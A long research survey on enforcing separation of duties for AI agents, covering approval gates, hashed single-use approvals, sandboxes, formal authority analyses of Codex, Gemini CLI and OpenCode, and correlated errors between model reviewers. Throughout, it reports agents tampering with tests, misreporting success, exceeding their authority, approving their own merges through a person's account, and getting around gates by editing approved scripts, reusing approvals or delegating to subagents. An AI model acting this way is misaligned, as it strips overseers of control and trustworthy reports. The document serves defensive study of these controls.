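Collecting more reports does not fix this. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* gathers 3,607 public complaints about AI agents, of which a model classified 45 (1.2%) as test tampering. Nobody knows how many sessions produced these complaints, so the 1.2% doesn't show how often tampering happens per session. Users are also likely to miss test tampering, because they see a passing test. Zhang's finding that agents misrepresented success in around 2% of sessions is more informative, since it comes from a known number of sessions.

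### Letting agents test without letting them certify

An obvious objection is that agents should test their work and that it would be foolish to stop them. An agent that runs its pricing function on a 25-cent call may notice the 12 and recheck the tariff. *REAgent* (2026) presents a system that resolves software issues by working from explicit requirements, and its results support the objection. The paper counts a test as correct if it reproduces the original bug and passes on the known fix or, for tests of existing behaviour, if it passes both before and after the fix. Only 12.97% of tests from a plain prompt were correct. The requirement-driven method raised the average to between 23% and 46%, depending on the benchmark and model. Although most of the tests were still wrong, they improved the system's results.

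This seems to conflict with Chen and colleagues' finding that writing tests made no significant difference. The most likely explanation is that REAgent derives its tests from requirements and depends on them throughout, while the agents that Chen and colleagues studied chose what tests to write, and many of those tests mostly printed values.

The REAgent figures are also a good argument against using such tests as the gate. If a test is wrong, an agent can investigate the failure, decide that the test is at fault and discard it, losing some computing time. A gate applies the test regardless, so if more than half of its tests are wrong, it will reject good changes and, where a test shares the code's fault, accept bad ones.

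An agent can write as many tests as it likes for its own use. The objection is to counting them toward its merge. In practice the two uses are hard to separate, because many projects run every test file in the repository as part of the required check. A new test becomes part of that check as soon as the agent adds it to the pull request, which is how the billing agent's test came to count.

A company can prevent an agent from loosening a test to get its own change through by running the required check with the test files from the main branch, where the agent cannot edit them. This is harder when a change is supposed to alter what the program does. For example, if the old billing code wrongly charged for the whole month, a test that expects the full charge should fail after the fix, and somebody has to update it. If the agent updates it unsupervised, the agent is again writing the test that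 its own change must pass.

Another party therefore has to approve new or changed expected answers. This need not take long, because the reviewer can compare a short list of inputs and answers with the contract without reading the code. The billing agent's test didn't specify a month, and anyone who knew the contract would have asked which month it was.

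## A controlled test of separate planner, gate, executor and auditor

Having someone else approve an agent's work helps only if the agent cannot act without the approval and cannot change the work after getting it. In September 2026 Jing, an independent researcher in China, built a system to enforce both conditions and tested it on 313 attempted actions. This is probably the closest anyone has come to a controlled experiment on segregation of duties for agents, because Jing could add safeguards and see which attacks still succeeded.

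### From proposal to action

Jing divides an agent's action among four roles:

1. A planner drafts the action, either as an ordinary command or as a form with fixed fields, such as "delete" and the full path of a file.
2. A policy gate compares the draft with a file of 17 rules and allows it, refuses it or asks a person. If nobody answers in time, the gate refuses.
3. An executor checks that the approval is still valid and runs the action.
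4. An auditor reads the log later and reports anything unresolved.

The gate is ordinary code, so the agent's arguments cannot change its decisions. The gate, its rules and the log are in a part of the computer that the agent is not supposed to be able to write to. Jing assumes that the agent is hostile or controlled by an attacker.

Suppose a user asks an agent to free disk space. The agent writes a script that empties a folder of old builds, and the gate prompts the user to approve it. When the user approves, the gate stores a hash of the script with the approval. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file's contents, and changing even one character produces a different hash. Before running the script, the executor computes the hash again. If the two hashes match and the approval hasn't been used before, the executor runs the script and marks the approval as used.

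Without the hash, the agent could get the script approved, edit it to delete the user's whole project, and run it on the old approval. The single-use rule stops the agent from running the unedited script again a week later, when the same folder holds the only copy of a new release. The hash would still match, but the user only agreed to delete what was in the folder when they approved the script.

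Jing added both checks after tests showed they were needed. Once the executor rechecked the file, the system blocked 90.3% of changes made after approval, up from 61.3%. In a separate trial with a decoy file, two of seven altered scripts deleted the decoy before this fix, and none of the seven ran after it. Once approvals were single-use, the system blocked 100% of reused approvals, up from 77.8%.

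EU banks must work in much the same way. Under *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018), a bank may accept an online payment's confirmation code only once, and any change to the amount or payee invalidates the code.

Software for building agents is often less strict. Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026), in *Approve What, Exactly?*, audited ten agent runtimes, the programs that run an agent and its tools. For eight approval mechanisms, they could test whether the approved action was the one that ran. In four of these, another party or program could change the action after approval. In five, an approval worked a second time if someone restored the run to an earlier state. A careful developer can correct several of these default behaviours.

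A hash of the script is not always enough, because a script's effect can depend on things outside it. *Names Are Not Objects* (Commey, 2026) presents a similar system for coding agents. In an early version, an agent could get approval for a commit, which saves a set of changes to a repository, and then alter the set before running the same command. The system's approvals therefore also cover the state of the repository.

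*The Verifiable Action Card* (Irshad, Mughees and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to agents that use a web browser. Just before the browser acts, the system checks that the action is still the one the user approved. Without the system, attacks succeeded 68% to 100% of the time, depending on the model. With it, no attacks succeeded, and the agents completed 78% of legitimate tasks. The system also changes what the user sees before approving, so the recheck may not account for all of the reduction in successful attacks.

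Approvers can catch far more harmful requests when they see the action itself instead of only the agent's description of it. Kodathala and colleagues asked 15 models to approve or refuse 23 harmful requests and 11 harmless ones. The models refused 30% of the harmful requests when they saw only the agent's description, and 98% when trusted software displayed the action. With the action displayed, they also refused 16% of the harmless requests, mostly because the test messages contained placeholder text. Hiding the agent's explanation as well made almost no further difference.

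None of this catches an honest mistake that the approver shares, such as the billing agent's division by 30.

### Attacks stopped at each step

Jing's 313 cases consist of 54 normal tasks, 74 openly dangerous operations, 122 attempts to get a dangerous operation past the gate in disguise, 31 misuses of an approval, and 32 cases in which something the gate relies on is broken or missing. Jing tested eight variants of the system, and the table shows the five easiest to compare. The table's attack figures cover the 117 disguised operations that could have run.

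| Variant | Successful attacks | Changes after approval blocked | Normal tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | 98.3% | | 100% |
| Simple gate that checks the text of commands | 43.6% | 2 of 27 | 100% |
| Full layer | 30.8% | 61.3% | 100% |
| Full layer, and the executor rechecks the file | 30.8% | 90.3% | 100% |
| The same, inside an operating-system sandbox | 7.7% | 90.3% | 88.9% |

Only the last two steps each add a single safeguard. The step from the simple gate to the full layer adds several at once, including the audit log and the form with fixed fields, so nobody can tell which helped.

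These rates count a request for human approval as permission because Jing assumed that the agent might answer its own request, which would be self-authorisation. Fewer attacks would succeed if a person refused those requests, but the headline results don't show how many fewer.

The 7.7% does not apply to every kind of dangerous action. Jing also reports that the final system wrongly allowed 23.0% of dangerous actions, which matches 17 of the 74 openly dangerous operations. In some of these, the system may have asked a person, which Jing counted as permission. When a part was broken or missing, the system safely refused to act 87.5% of the time.

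The 7.7% also comes from a simulation of the sandbox. To check it, Jing ran 94 of the attacks in the real sandbox. Of the 66 that gave a usable result, 5 took effect, or 7.6%. The close match is largely a coincidence, because the simulation gives 3.0% for the same 66 attacks, and none of the five attacks predicted to succeed in the simulation was among the five that did. The real result is also less serious than 7.6% suggests, since three of the five attacks only deleted files inside the agent's own workspace. One attack clearly escaped the sandbox and deleted a decoy file elsewhere on the machine.

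Jing built the system, wrote the tests and ran them on a single Windows computer. Jing finalised the tests before evaluating any version and never changed them to suit one. The tests exposed four faults, and the final version includes the repairs, so it would probably do somewhat worse on attacks outside the tests than it did on these. One fault had made the gate refuse some actions by accident, which made it look stricter than it was.

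### Telling a model to ask first

A simpler safeguard is to tell the agent to seek approval. Jing gave this instruction to Claude Opus 5, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GPT-6 Astra, and asked each model to rule on 150 of the cases five times. Together, the models permitted 78.1% of the dangerous operations.

The 78.1% figure includes requests for approval, which Jing again counted as permission although the instruction required the models to ask. By this count GPT-6 Astra permitted every dangerous operation, even though it answered "ask" in 32.7% of decisions across all the cases. The figure therefore shows what would happen if agents could grant their own requests, and the models probably disobeyed the instruction less often than that.

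The models were also less consistent than a rule-based gate, which gives the same answer to the same case every time. Jing used the setting that should make the models' answers most predictable, but all five answers agreed in only 48.7% to 71.3% of cases, depending on the model.

Disguised attacks succeeded in 89.8% to 100% of cases against the three models. The models had no sandbox, so the fairest comparison is with the full layer when it also ran without one, where 30.8% of disguised attacks got through. The models were tested on 59 disguised attacks and the layer on 117, but the difference in samples is unlikely to explain so large a gap.

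Instructions have worked better in other experiments. In *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026), adding an organisation's rules to the prompt cut violations in risky cases from 95.3% to 40.7%, even though the agents lacked some of the facts they needed to apply the rules. *AgentPolicyForge* (2026) reports a larger effect. Agents that had not seen the policy broke it in over 98% of test episodes, whereas Claude Sonnet 5 broke it in about 15% when given the policy. A separate model trained to judge the agent's proposed actions lowered this to about 8% and refused slightly fewer legitimate requests.

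The same written policy can also affect models differently. In *SOCpilot* (2026), a study of agents that help respond to security incidents, a policy slightly reduced violations by GPT-5.2 but greatly increased those by Claude Sonnet 4.6. Enforcing the rules in code reduced the risk without reducing the share of tasks covered. A written policy is worth including, but a company would have to test it again with every new model.

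Agents also overstep when nobody is attacking them. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 286 tasks developed from 44 real cases in which an agent exceeded its instructions. In a typical case, a user asks which emails could be deleted, and the agent deletes some of them. Four models, each run in three agent programs, exceeded their authority in 19.2% of 6,864 runs. The rate ranged from 10.5% to 26.6% across configurations, and more reasoning made almost no difference.

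Zhang and colleagues deliberately left the forbidden actions possible, so the 19.2% applies to agents without an enforced gate. The rate in everyday use is probably lower, because each task applies some pressure to overstep. In matched tasks, agents overstepped more often under ordinary pressures than under planted malicious instructions (23.5% against 17.6%). A gate that checks only for signs of an attack would miss many of these cases.

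Agents that consulted the user before finishing overstepped in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for the rest. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for model and task type, but it does not prove that asking made the agents more careful, because they chose when to ask, a choice that a gate would take away.

### What the system costs to run

Jing's final system refused 6 of the 54 normal tasks, or 11.1%. The simulation had refused 11, five of them wrongly, because it treated reading a file as writing to it. The gate's rules refused none of the 54. The final system's six refusals happened mainly because the gate allowed work in folders where the sandbox did not let the agent write. Aligning the two should prevent many of these refusals.

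The more steps a job has, the more likely it is that one will be refused. Commey's system completed 43 of 46 single operations but only 4 of 7 workflows, because one refused step ended the whole workflow. A real agent might have found a permitted alternative to the refused step, but these tests followed a fixed script.

Looking for a way around restrictions also costs money. In *Permission Denied*, Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026) ran 12 coding agents under network, file and privilege restrictions like those at large companies. Under the strictest policy, the share of tasks completed fell by between 7.1 and 18.3 percentage points, and the average cost of a task rose by between 16% and 167%. The agent whose completion rate fell least had the largest rise in cost. The researchers found no permitted solution for seven of the 89 tasks.

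Jing's gate itself takes almost no time per decision, but looking up past approvals gets slower as the log grows. Jing estimates that a few hundred decisions a day would fill 50,000 lines within a month or two. At that size, finding the newest record took 164 milliseconds and finding the oldest took 676. Searching backwards from the end of the log cut the time to less than 1 millisecond for the newest record and 228 for the oldest.

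A more serious problem was that records disappeared when several processes wrote to the log at once: 9.66% were lost with two writers and 31.32% with eight. Jing stopped the losses with a lock that lets only one process write at a time, which made each write about 4.5 times slower. The lock is worth the delay because the system also uses the log to check whether an approval has been used. A missing record could make a used approval look new, and the auditor might never find out.

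### Separation and confinement

The sandbox limits what the agent can reach, regardless of who approves its actions. The other safeguards separate the agent from the parties that approve and run its actions. Of Jing's 117 disguised attacks, 115 succeeded with no safeguards and 9 with all of them. The simple gate accounts for 64 of the 106 attacks stopped, the rest of the separation layer for 15, and the sandbox for 27. By this count, separation accounts for about three-quarters of the reduction.

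That share depends on the order in which Jing added the safeguards. The sandbox came last, so it was credited only with stopping attacks that the gate had missed, although it would also have stopped some that the gate caught. The benchmark doesn't show how many, because it has no variant with a sandbox but no gate. Jing also tested 88 attacks with the real sandbox on and off, and 45 that were refused with it on got through with it off. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of confinement, because switching off the sandbox also removed the automatic refusal of requests for wider access.

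The benchmark also tests only part of the separation. Each case starts with a finished action, so the results give no evidence about the planner. The auditor reads the log too late to stop anything. The gain before the sandbox comes mostly from rules that the agent could not rewrite and, where approvals were misused, from the executor's checks.

Those rules are safe from the agent only because something confines it. In Jing's first attempt to run the attacks without the sandbox, two of them reached the live installation and deleted a protected file. Commey measured this dependence more directly, using 74 attacks:

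| Protection | Successful attacks |
|---|---|
| None | 74 |
| List of permitted tools | 66 |
| The same list, with a sandbox around the commands the agent runs | 56 |
| Full system without the agent's own sandbox | 12 |
| Full system without approvals | 20 |
| Full system | 2 |

Without its own sandbox, the agent could edit the stored approvals and approve its own commit. With the sandbox but no approvals, it could still take sensitive actions that the sandbox allowed, such as committing unreviewed code. Removing either safeguard let more attacks through. That finding matters more than the exact numbers, because Commey wrote both the attacks and the defences and tested them on one small project.

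Strict confinement on its own also stops some useful work. *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (Singh and Srinivasa, 2026) tested one model in a sandbox without network access. It observed no harm from attacks, but the agent completed only 6 of 8 legitimate runs in one set and 12 of 24 in another, because some tasks required it to upload a report. Letting a separate program send approved requests restored the uploads, but the program also sent out secrets, because the approval covered only a request's destination, not its contents. A company that confines an agent will usually need such exceptions, and each one needs an approval that covers the whole action.

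Jing left collusion between agents out of scope. An agent cannot collude with a list of rules, but it might persuade the person who answers the gate's questions, or those questions might go to another agent under the same direction. The second agent's approval could still be self-authorisation even if it matched the script byte for byte and worked only once.

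## Formal analyses of who can authorise what

Jing and Commey attacked their own gates, so their results depend on which attacks they thought of. Researchers can also analyse a system's rules. Some list every group of parties that could bring about an action, and others prove that, under stated assumptions, an agent cannot take certain actions.

### The smallest group that can act

Chen and colleagues measure authority with their AuthorityLens framework. They start with a list of outcomes, such as reading a credentials file or deploying an application. For each outcome, they look for minimal sufficient coalitions, which are groups of principals who can bring it about together but would fail if any member dropped out.

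Their example is a bank that owes a client compensation. The only outcome on the list is that the money reaches the client's account.

| Bank | Who can do what | Smallest sufficient group | System authority | Authority separation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | The case handler has no access to payments | None | 0 | Undefined |
| B | The case handler can pay the client directly | Case handler | 1 | 1 |
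| C | The case handler can only request a payment, and a payment reviewer can only approve it | Case handler and payment reviewer | 1 | 2 |

The last two columns hold the framework's main measures. If the list has N outcomes and the system can bring about R of them, then:

System authority = R / N

Let m(x) be the number of principals in the smallest group that can bring about outcome x. Then:

Authority separation = (sum of m(x) over the R reachable outcomes) / R

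The smallest group may change as agents start and stop while a system runs, so Chen and colleagues use the smallest group that the system's settings ever allow. Bank B has a power that bank A lacks. Bank C has that power too, but one person can't use it alone.

A gate makes a difference only if it changes these groups. If an agent needs approval on one route to an outcome but can take another route that has no gate, the smallest group is still the agent alone. Chen and colleagues treat a login already set up on the machine as part of the surroundings, not as a participant. Their method would count the billing agent as able to merge its fix alone, even though the record also names Dana.

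### Thirteen configurations of three products

Chen and colleagues applied the framework to the coding agents Codex, Gemini CLI and OpenCode. Their list has 599 outcomes in 46 categories, from reading files to changing access rights and releasing software. They defined each outcome by its result, regardless of which tool the agent uses. For example, replacing a credential counts only if the new one works and the old one no longer does.

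The researchers read each product's source code and ran controlled trials in which they supplied the reviewers' decisions themselves. The results therefore show whose approval an action needs, but not how readily a reviewer would give it. The table covers ten of the 13 configurations.

| Configuration | Reachable outcomes | Need one principal | Need two | Need three | Authority separation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
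| Codex, user approves | 597 | 318 | 279 | 0 | 1.467 |
| Codex, model approves | 597 | 318 | 279 | 0 | 1.467 |
| Codex, Full Access | 599 | 599 | 0 | 0 | 1.000 |
| OpenCode, Build | 537 | 537 | 0 | 0 | 1.000 |
| OpenCode, Plan | 537 | 537 | 0 | 0 | 1.000 |
| Gemini CLI, Default | 552 | 79 | 473 | 0 | 1.857 |
| Gemini CLI, Default with model reviewer | 552 | 11 | 68 | 473 | 2.837 |
| Gemini CLI, Yolo | 552 | 545 | 7 | 0 | 1.013 |
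| Gemini CLI, Yolo with model reviewer | 552 | 11 | 534 | 7 | 1.993 |
| Gemini CLI, Plan | 76 | 69 | 7 | 0 | 1.092 |

Codex's Full Access mode adds only two outcomes to the 597 already possible in the approval modes. Its main effect is to remove the need for a second party. In the approval modes, 279 outcomes need both the assistant and a reviewer, and the other 318 need only one party, so the average number of parties needed per outcome is (318 × 1 + 279 × 2) / 597 = 1.467. In Full Access, the assistant can bring about every outcome alone.

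OpenCode's Plan mode stops the main agent from using the editing tool, but the agent can still change files from the command line or start a Build subagent, which has the editing tool. An agent in Plan mode can therefore reach the same outcomes as one in Build mode, all without the user's involvement. Gemini CLI's Plan mode removes the command line, which cuts the number of reachable outcomes from 552 to 76.

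An agent can also get around an approval by delegating. With OpenCode's built-in file reader, the main agent needs the user's permission to open a project's .env file, which often holds passwords and keys, but an Explore subagent can open the same file without asking. An administrator who checked only the main agent's settings would miss this.

Gemini CLI's model reviewer adds a party without removing any outcomes. In Default mode, it raises the average from 1.857 to 2.837, and 473 outcomes then need the agent, the user and the reviewer. The agent can still produce 11 outcomes alone, because they occur before the request reaches the reviewer.

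The analysis also supports Commey's finding that approvals need to be backed by confinement. Codex requires review for certain deletion commands, but Chen and colleagues found ways around this check. Codex could therefore delete files in its workspace without review, though the sandbox still blocked deletions outside the workspace until a reviewer approved them. OpenCode had a similar gap and no sandbox, so its agent could delete files outside the workspace without the user's approval. Chen and colleagues reported the gaps to both developers in September 2026.

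### A second holder or a second signature

Adding an agent replicates authority if the new agent can also act alone, and separates authority if the first agent now needs the new agent's consent. Chen and colleagues distinguish the two cases by scoring each principal.

For a principal p and an outcome x, let d(p, x) be the size of the smallest minimal sufficient coalition that includes p. The principal scores 1/d(p, x) for that outcome, or 0 if no such group includes it. The overall score is the average over all N outcomes:

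Principal authority of p = (sum of 1/d(p, x) over all outcomes) / N

When the user approves actions in Codex, the assistant earns one point for each of the 318 outcomes it can bring about alone, half a point for each of the 279 it shares with the user, and nothing for the two it cannot reach. Its score is (318 + 279/2) / 599 = 0.764, and the user's is (279/2) / 599 = 0.233.

With a single outcome, the difference between the two designs is easy to see:

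| Design | Smallest sufficient groups | First agent's score | Added agent's score | Principals needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent acts alone | {A} | 1 | No added agent | 1 |
| Replication: B can also act alone | {A}, {B} | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Separation: A needs R's consent | {A, R} | 1/2 | 1/2 | 2 |

The scores are not shares of a fixed total, so replication does not change the first agent's score, while separation halves it. When a Codex assistant starts a subagent, the subagent inherits the assistant's permissions and approval settings and also scores 0.764. Ten such subagents would add ten holders of the same power, but the average number of principals needed would still be 1.467.

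A high score does not make a principal's consent necessary. If A can bring about an outcome alone, and B and C can do so together, B and C each score 1/2, but A can act without them. To find out whether an action needs a reviewer, a company should look at the smallest group that can carry it out.

Reviewers can also hold power. The model that approves actions in Codex scores 0.457, more than the user does in the same role, because it can bring about 134 outcomes by itself: (134 + 279/2) / 599 = 0.457. Its nominally read-only permissions restrict only its access to files. In one trial, it cancelled uncommitted changes in a database through a connection that was already open. The assistant can also bring about all 134 outcomes alone, so the reviewer's power does not weaken the approvals, but an attacker who hijacks the reviewer could use that power.

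### What the count assumes about reviewers

Codex has an authority separation of 1.467 whether a person or a model approves its actions, because Chen and colleagues count every reviewer as a full principal, however independent or diligent it is. A reviewer that the agent itself had started and briefed would also count if the gate required its approval.

These averages depend heavily on this assumption. If Codex's model reviewer always agreed with the assistant, the 279 shared outcomes would in effect need only one decision, and the average would fall from 1.467 to 1. Assuming the same agreement for Gemini CLI in Default mode would cancel the whole gain from 1.857 to 2.837. How much of the gain is real depends on how often the reviewer refuses what the agent wrongly proposes, and nobody can determine that by reading source code. The same doubt applies to people, who accept most permission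 prompts.

*Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?* (2026) counts principals more strictly. It defines them as holders of independent credentials, so ten agents that share one login count once. This would deal with the billing agent's use of Dana's account, but two agents with separate credentials could still take orders from the same parent. The paper also separates the ability to send a message, to sign an authorisation and to request an action. An agent may pass on the message that a manager approved a refund without being able to sign the approval or make the payment.

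The averages also give every outcome equal weight, so changing a command-line shortcut counts as much as deploying an application. A product could raise its average by adding approvals to harmless actions while still letting one agent make payments alone. The figures describe versions from August 2026, and if Chen and colleagues missed a route, some outcomes could need fewer principals than they found.

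### L3M's separation rule

AuthorityLens measures existing products, while *L3M*, by Eisenach, George and colleagues at Amazon (2026), describes a system with segregation of duties in its design. L3M is a harness, the software that turns a model's requests into actions. It is written in Lean, a programming language that can also be used to write mathematical proofs for a computer to check.

One formal analysis proposes that no party that can author an effect may also authorise it. It compares this rule to an operating system protection that stops a region of memory from being both writable and executable, so that an attacker who can write there cannot run what they wrote.

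Each L3M agent has a grant, a record of what it may do. When the agent starts, the harness creates a token for each permission in the grant, and every tool needs the right token to act. A malicious web page can change the model's requests but cannot give it a token. An agent may never grant permissions to itself. It may grant them to the agents it starts, but the harness refuses any request for a subagent with wider permissions than its own.

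L3M's treatment of Makefiles shows how a human approval works under the rule. A Makefile is a list of commands for building a program, so an agent that could both edit and run one could run almost anything. The process has four steps:

1. The agent edits the Makefile but cannot run it.
2. A person reads it and approves it with a command that only people can use.
3. L3M stores a hash of the Makefile, the files it includes and the scripts it calls, in a place that no agent session can write to.
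4. L3M runs the Makefile only while the hash still matches, and accepts no extra instructions from the model.

If the agent changes one character, the approval lapses until a person approves the file again. Unlike Jing's single-use approvals, this one covers any number of runs. That suits a build that runs many times a day, but something outside the approved files could change between runs.

Other separations in L3M are optional. In one, a builder agent can compile a program but not run it, and a runner agent can run the result but not change it. Their parent passes the finished program, identified by its hash, from the builder to the runner. If a web page hijacks the builder, the code the builder produces won't be run unless the parent hands it over.

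This arrangement does not restrain the parent agent. A subagent's permissions cannot exceed its parent's, so an agent that starts both a builder and a runner must itself have permission to do both jobs. In AuthorityLens terms, the smallest sufficient group is still the parent alone. To separate the duties fully, a person would have to set up the builder and runner independently or require someone else to approve the hand-off.

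By default, L3M also has a model review any action that L3M can neither undo nor confine with a token. The reviewer has no tools, unlike the one in Codex, and judges the action from the request and the agent's stated reason. If the reviewer objects, the agent can withdraw the request, find a safer way to do the work or defend its choice. If they still disagree after another round, L3M asks a person. The exchange takes extra time and computation.

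In unattended sessions, L3M refuses disputed actions unless the user has told it to approve them. If the user has, an agent can overcome the reviewer's objection simply by continuing to disagree. Eisenach and colleagues rely on the tokens to limit the damage and do not treat the reviewer as a boundary, noting that the agent's stated reason can leave out important facts.

### What L3M's proofs cover

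Eisenach and colleagues list seven main guarantees. All of them assume that Lean's proof checker is correct, and each has further limits:

| What they proved | What the proof assumes or covers | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A file tool cannot name a location outside the agent's folders | Only the text of the location | Links that lead elsewhere, which L3M checks when the tool runs |
| A new agent's grant never exceeds its parent's, and no agent grants permissions to itself | Permission records that agents can write | Permissions that a person grants later |
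| L3M creates a token only for a permission in the agent's grant | The step that creates tokens | Whether anyone can forge a token, which checks during the build prevent without a proof |
| The budgets an agent lends to subagents, plus what it keeps, never exceed its own | One batch of loans | Later loans and repayments |
| A tool that an agent writes for itself uses only permitted components | Components that the tool names directly, and trusted software that loads and runs it | Whether a malicious tool could still escape, which the authors argue against and test for |
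| An agent cannot skip review of an action that L3M can neither undo nor confine | The default review setting | Whether the reviewer judges correctly |
| L3M can restore the old contents of a file that an agent edited | Git, the software that stores the old contents, returns them intact | Anything that has already left the machine |

The second guarantee limits the permissions of every agent in a family to the first agent's written grant plus, at each generation, the parent's own branches and some permissions to send messages. Eisenach and colleagues proved with a counterexample that the written grant alone is too narrow a limit, because a subagent also gets access to its parent's own branches, which the parent's grant does not list. An informal argument could easily have missed this exception.

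The seven guarantees do not include the lapse of a Makefile's approval, although there is a proof that an approved run takes no instructions from the model. The proofs cover individual checks, not a whole session, and the argument that these checks work together is informal. It depends on the operating system, the Lean compiler and several other programs, as well as on the person who writes the first grant. L3M will not stop that person from giving one agent both confidential files and access to any website.

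The theorems also do not cover whether an action is a good idea. The billing agent's division by 30 would violate none of them, because it would be an ordinary edit to a file the agent is allowed to change.

If an agent works on L3M itself, a change that breaks a theorem will not build, but the agent could weaken the theorem until the change passes, much as a coding agent can loosen a test. Eisenach and colleagues therefore recommend that someone other than that agent control the theorems and the criteria for judging its work.

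### When the agent supplies the facts

An approval check that applies its rules perfectly will still give the wrong answer if it receives false information. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems* (Goujon, 2026) makes this point about AAM/5C, a design for company computer systems in which one component proposes an action, a second decides whether the rules allow it, a third issues a permit and a fourth checks the permit before the action is carried out. The second component always gives the same answer to the same input, but an agent that falsifies the input gets what Goujon calls "a deterministic and false verdict".

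Goujon's remedy is to sort the facts by source. A fact is attested if a component other than the agent under evaluation produced or signed it, and self-declared if the agent supplied it. A gate may grant permission based only on attested facts. Self-declared facts may only make the gate stricter.

Goujon illustrates this with a rule for price discounts, to which the following figures are an invented addition. Suppose the company allows discounts of up to 20% on current products and 40% on discontinued ones. The agent also reports a score for how well the discount fits its goals, and if the score is below 0.85 the limit falls to 5%. The agent proposes 15% off a current product:

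- If it reports a score of 0.9, the gate allows the discount.
- If it reports 0.7, or no score at all, the gate refuses.
- If it asks for 30% instead, the gate refuses even with a perfect score.

Suppose the agent, not the stock system, tells the gate which products are current. The agent can then call the product discontinued and get the 30% discount, even though the gate applies every rule correctly. The score helps only when the agent is honest about its doubts, because a dishonest agent can always report 0.9.

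A missing fact can be as harmful as a false one. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that checks each action against formal rules and treats any fact it cannot establish as false. If a rule blocks payments without an approval, a payment with no record of approval stays blocked. But if a rule blocks emails that contain secrets, a missing record that a file was secret lets the email through. Palumbo and colleagues state that their guarantees depend on the monitor intercepting every relevant action and receiving accurate facts about it.

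*Governing Actions, Not Agents* (2026) proposes getting facts from outside the agent. Before an agent can deploy software, three separate services must sign statements about the tests, the code review and the security scan. Each statement carries an identifier for the deployment the agent has declared, and expires so that the agent cannot reuse it later. A central service checks the statements before it applies the company's rules.

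This would stop an agent from inventing a test result, but it would not necessarily have stopped the billing agent. The testing service could truthfully sign that the test had passed, and the review service could truthfully sign that Dana's account had approved the change. A signature shows who reported a fact, but not whether the fact came about independently of the agent, so the services would also have to attest to who wrote the test and who controlled the account.

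Facts that are each true can also mislead when combined. At Bashi AI, some merges had genuine approvals, but for earlier revisions. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (2026) describes a design to prevent this, in which the service that carries out an action checks, when it does so, that all the supporting facts are current and apply to that exact action. If someone withdraws an approval while the agent is preparing a deployment, the deployment fails. The paper includes computer-checked proofs in Lean of parts of this design.

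The monitor that Palumbo and colleagues built could help detect self-authorisation, because it records which party produced each event and what may have influenced it. A company could write a rule that blocks a merge if the agent requesting it, or any agent it started, issued the approval. The rule should not block every approval that the agent influenced, since a reviewer has to read the agent's work. To detect that the billing agent submitted the approval, the monitor would need to record the agent's commands, because GitHub's records would attribute the approval to Dana.

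Somebody still has to ensure that the sources of attested facts are honest. In Goujon's design, the component that issues permits also reports on whether agents are behaving suspiciously. It cannot issue a permit without a favourable decision, but it could obtain one by giving a false report. Goujon limits such risks by giving the keys for signing rules, decisions, permits and logs to different holders, so that nobody can authorise an action and then erase the evidence.

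Changes to the rules follow the same principle as self-declared facts. Two people must sign any change that gives agents more freedom, but either of them can tighten a rule immediately. At Bashi AI, this would have stopped an agent session from suspending the approval rule by itself, as long as the session could not use both people's keys. Goujon's argument that the components cannot easily collude is informal, and nobody has produced a computer-checked proof of it or tested the design in a working system.

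## Whether separate instances really judge separately

A model reviewer is a useful check only if it can detect wrong actions that the proposing agent misses. An instance with its own account, context and instructions may still make the same error as the instance it reviews.

A second instance can fail as a check in four ways. The table shows each one for the billing fix, where a coding agent divides the monthly price by 30 although the contract uses the actual number of days in the month.

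| Failure | How the reviewer comes to approve the fix | Needs contact? | Collusion? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communication | The coding agent leaves it a note that the fix needs no more checking, and it goes along | Yes | Yes |
| Shared aims | It notices the problem but approves anyway, because it also has instructions to get the fix merged | No | Yes |
| Shared mistakes | It also assumes that every month has 30 days | No | No |
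| Favouritism | It has doubts but lets them go, because the code looks like code it would have written | No | No |

Collusion means acting together to defeat a control. It is the main worry with people, since fraud losses rise with the number of accomplices. Two instances of a model can let a bad action through without colluding, because they can share a tendency to be wrong on the same cases. This tendency, called correlated error, requires neither contact nor a common goal. Cutting off all communication between the two billing agents would not make the reviewer more likely to look up the contract.

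### What shared mistakes do to a review

Suppose a coding agent gets 5% of its actions wrong and a reviewer misses 10% of wrong actions. If the reviewer is equally likely to miss any wrong action, 0.5% of all actions (10% of 5%) are wrong and get through.

Now suppose the reviewer would make 60% of the agent's errors itself, and so always approves them. It still misses 10% of the other errors, so it passes 60% + (10% × 40%) = 64% of all errors, or 3.2% of all actions.

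Adding a second reviewer of the same kind hardly helps. Both reviewers still approve the 60% of errors that they share with the agent, though together they miss only 1% of the rest. They pass 60.4% of the errors, or 3.02% of all actions.

In general, let e be the agent's error rate, s the fraction of its errors that the reviewers share, m the fraction of the remaining errors that each reviewer misses, and k the number of reviewers. Then:

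Bad actions that pass = e × (s + (1 − s) × m^k)

Adding reviewers shrinks only the part that contains k. In this example, the rate cannot fall below e × s, which is 3%, however many reviewers are added.

An agent on a long task may take hundreds of actions. If each action independently has probability p of being bad and passing review, the chance that at least one bad action passes in 100 is 1 − (1 − p)^100.

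| Review | Bad actions that pass | Chance of at least one in 100 actions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 99% |
| One independent reviewer | 0.5% | 39% |
| Two independent reviewers | 0.05% | 5% |
| One reviewer that shares 60% of the errors | 3.2% | 96% |
| Two reviewers that share the same 60% | 3.02% | 95% |

Even if the reviewer shared only 20% of the agent's errors, 1.4% of actions would be bad and still pass review, and the chance of at least one such action in 100 would be 76%.

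The last column assumes that errors fall randomly across actions, but real errors cluster. For example, an agent that assumes every month has 30 days will repeat that mistake in every calculation involving a month. At the same average error rate, more tasks would then finish without any bad action, but the rest would contain several.

### How often models make the same mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compares models' answers to multiple-choice questions. The data from Stanford University's HELM leaderboard covered 71 models and 14,042 questions. When two of these models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, whereas random choice among the three wrong options would give 33%. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice.

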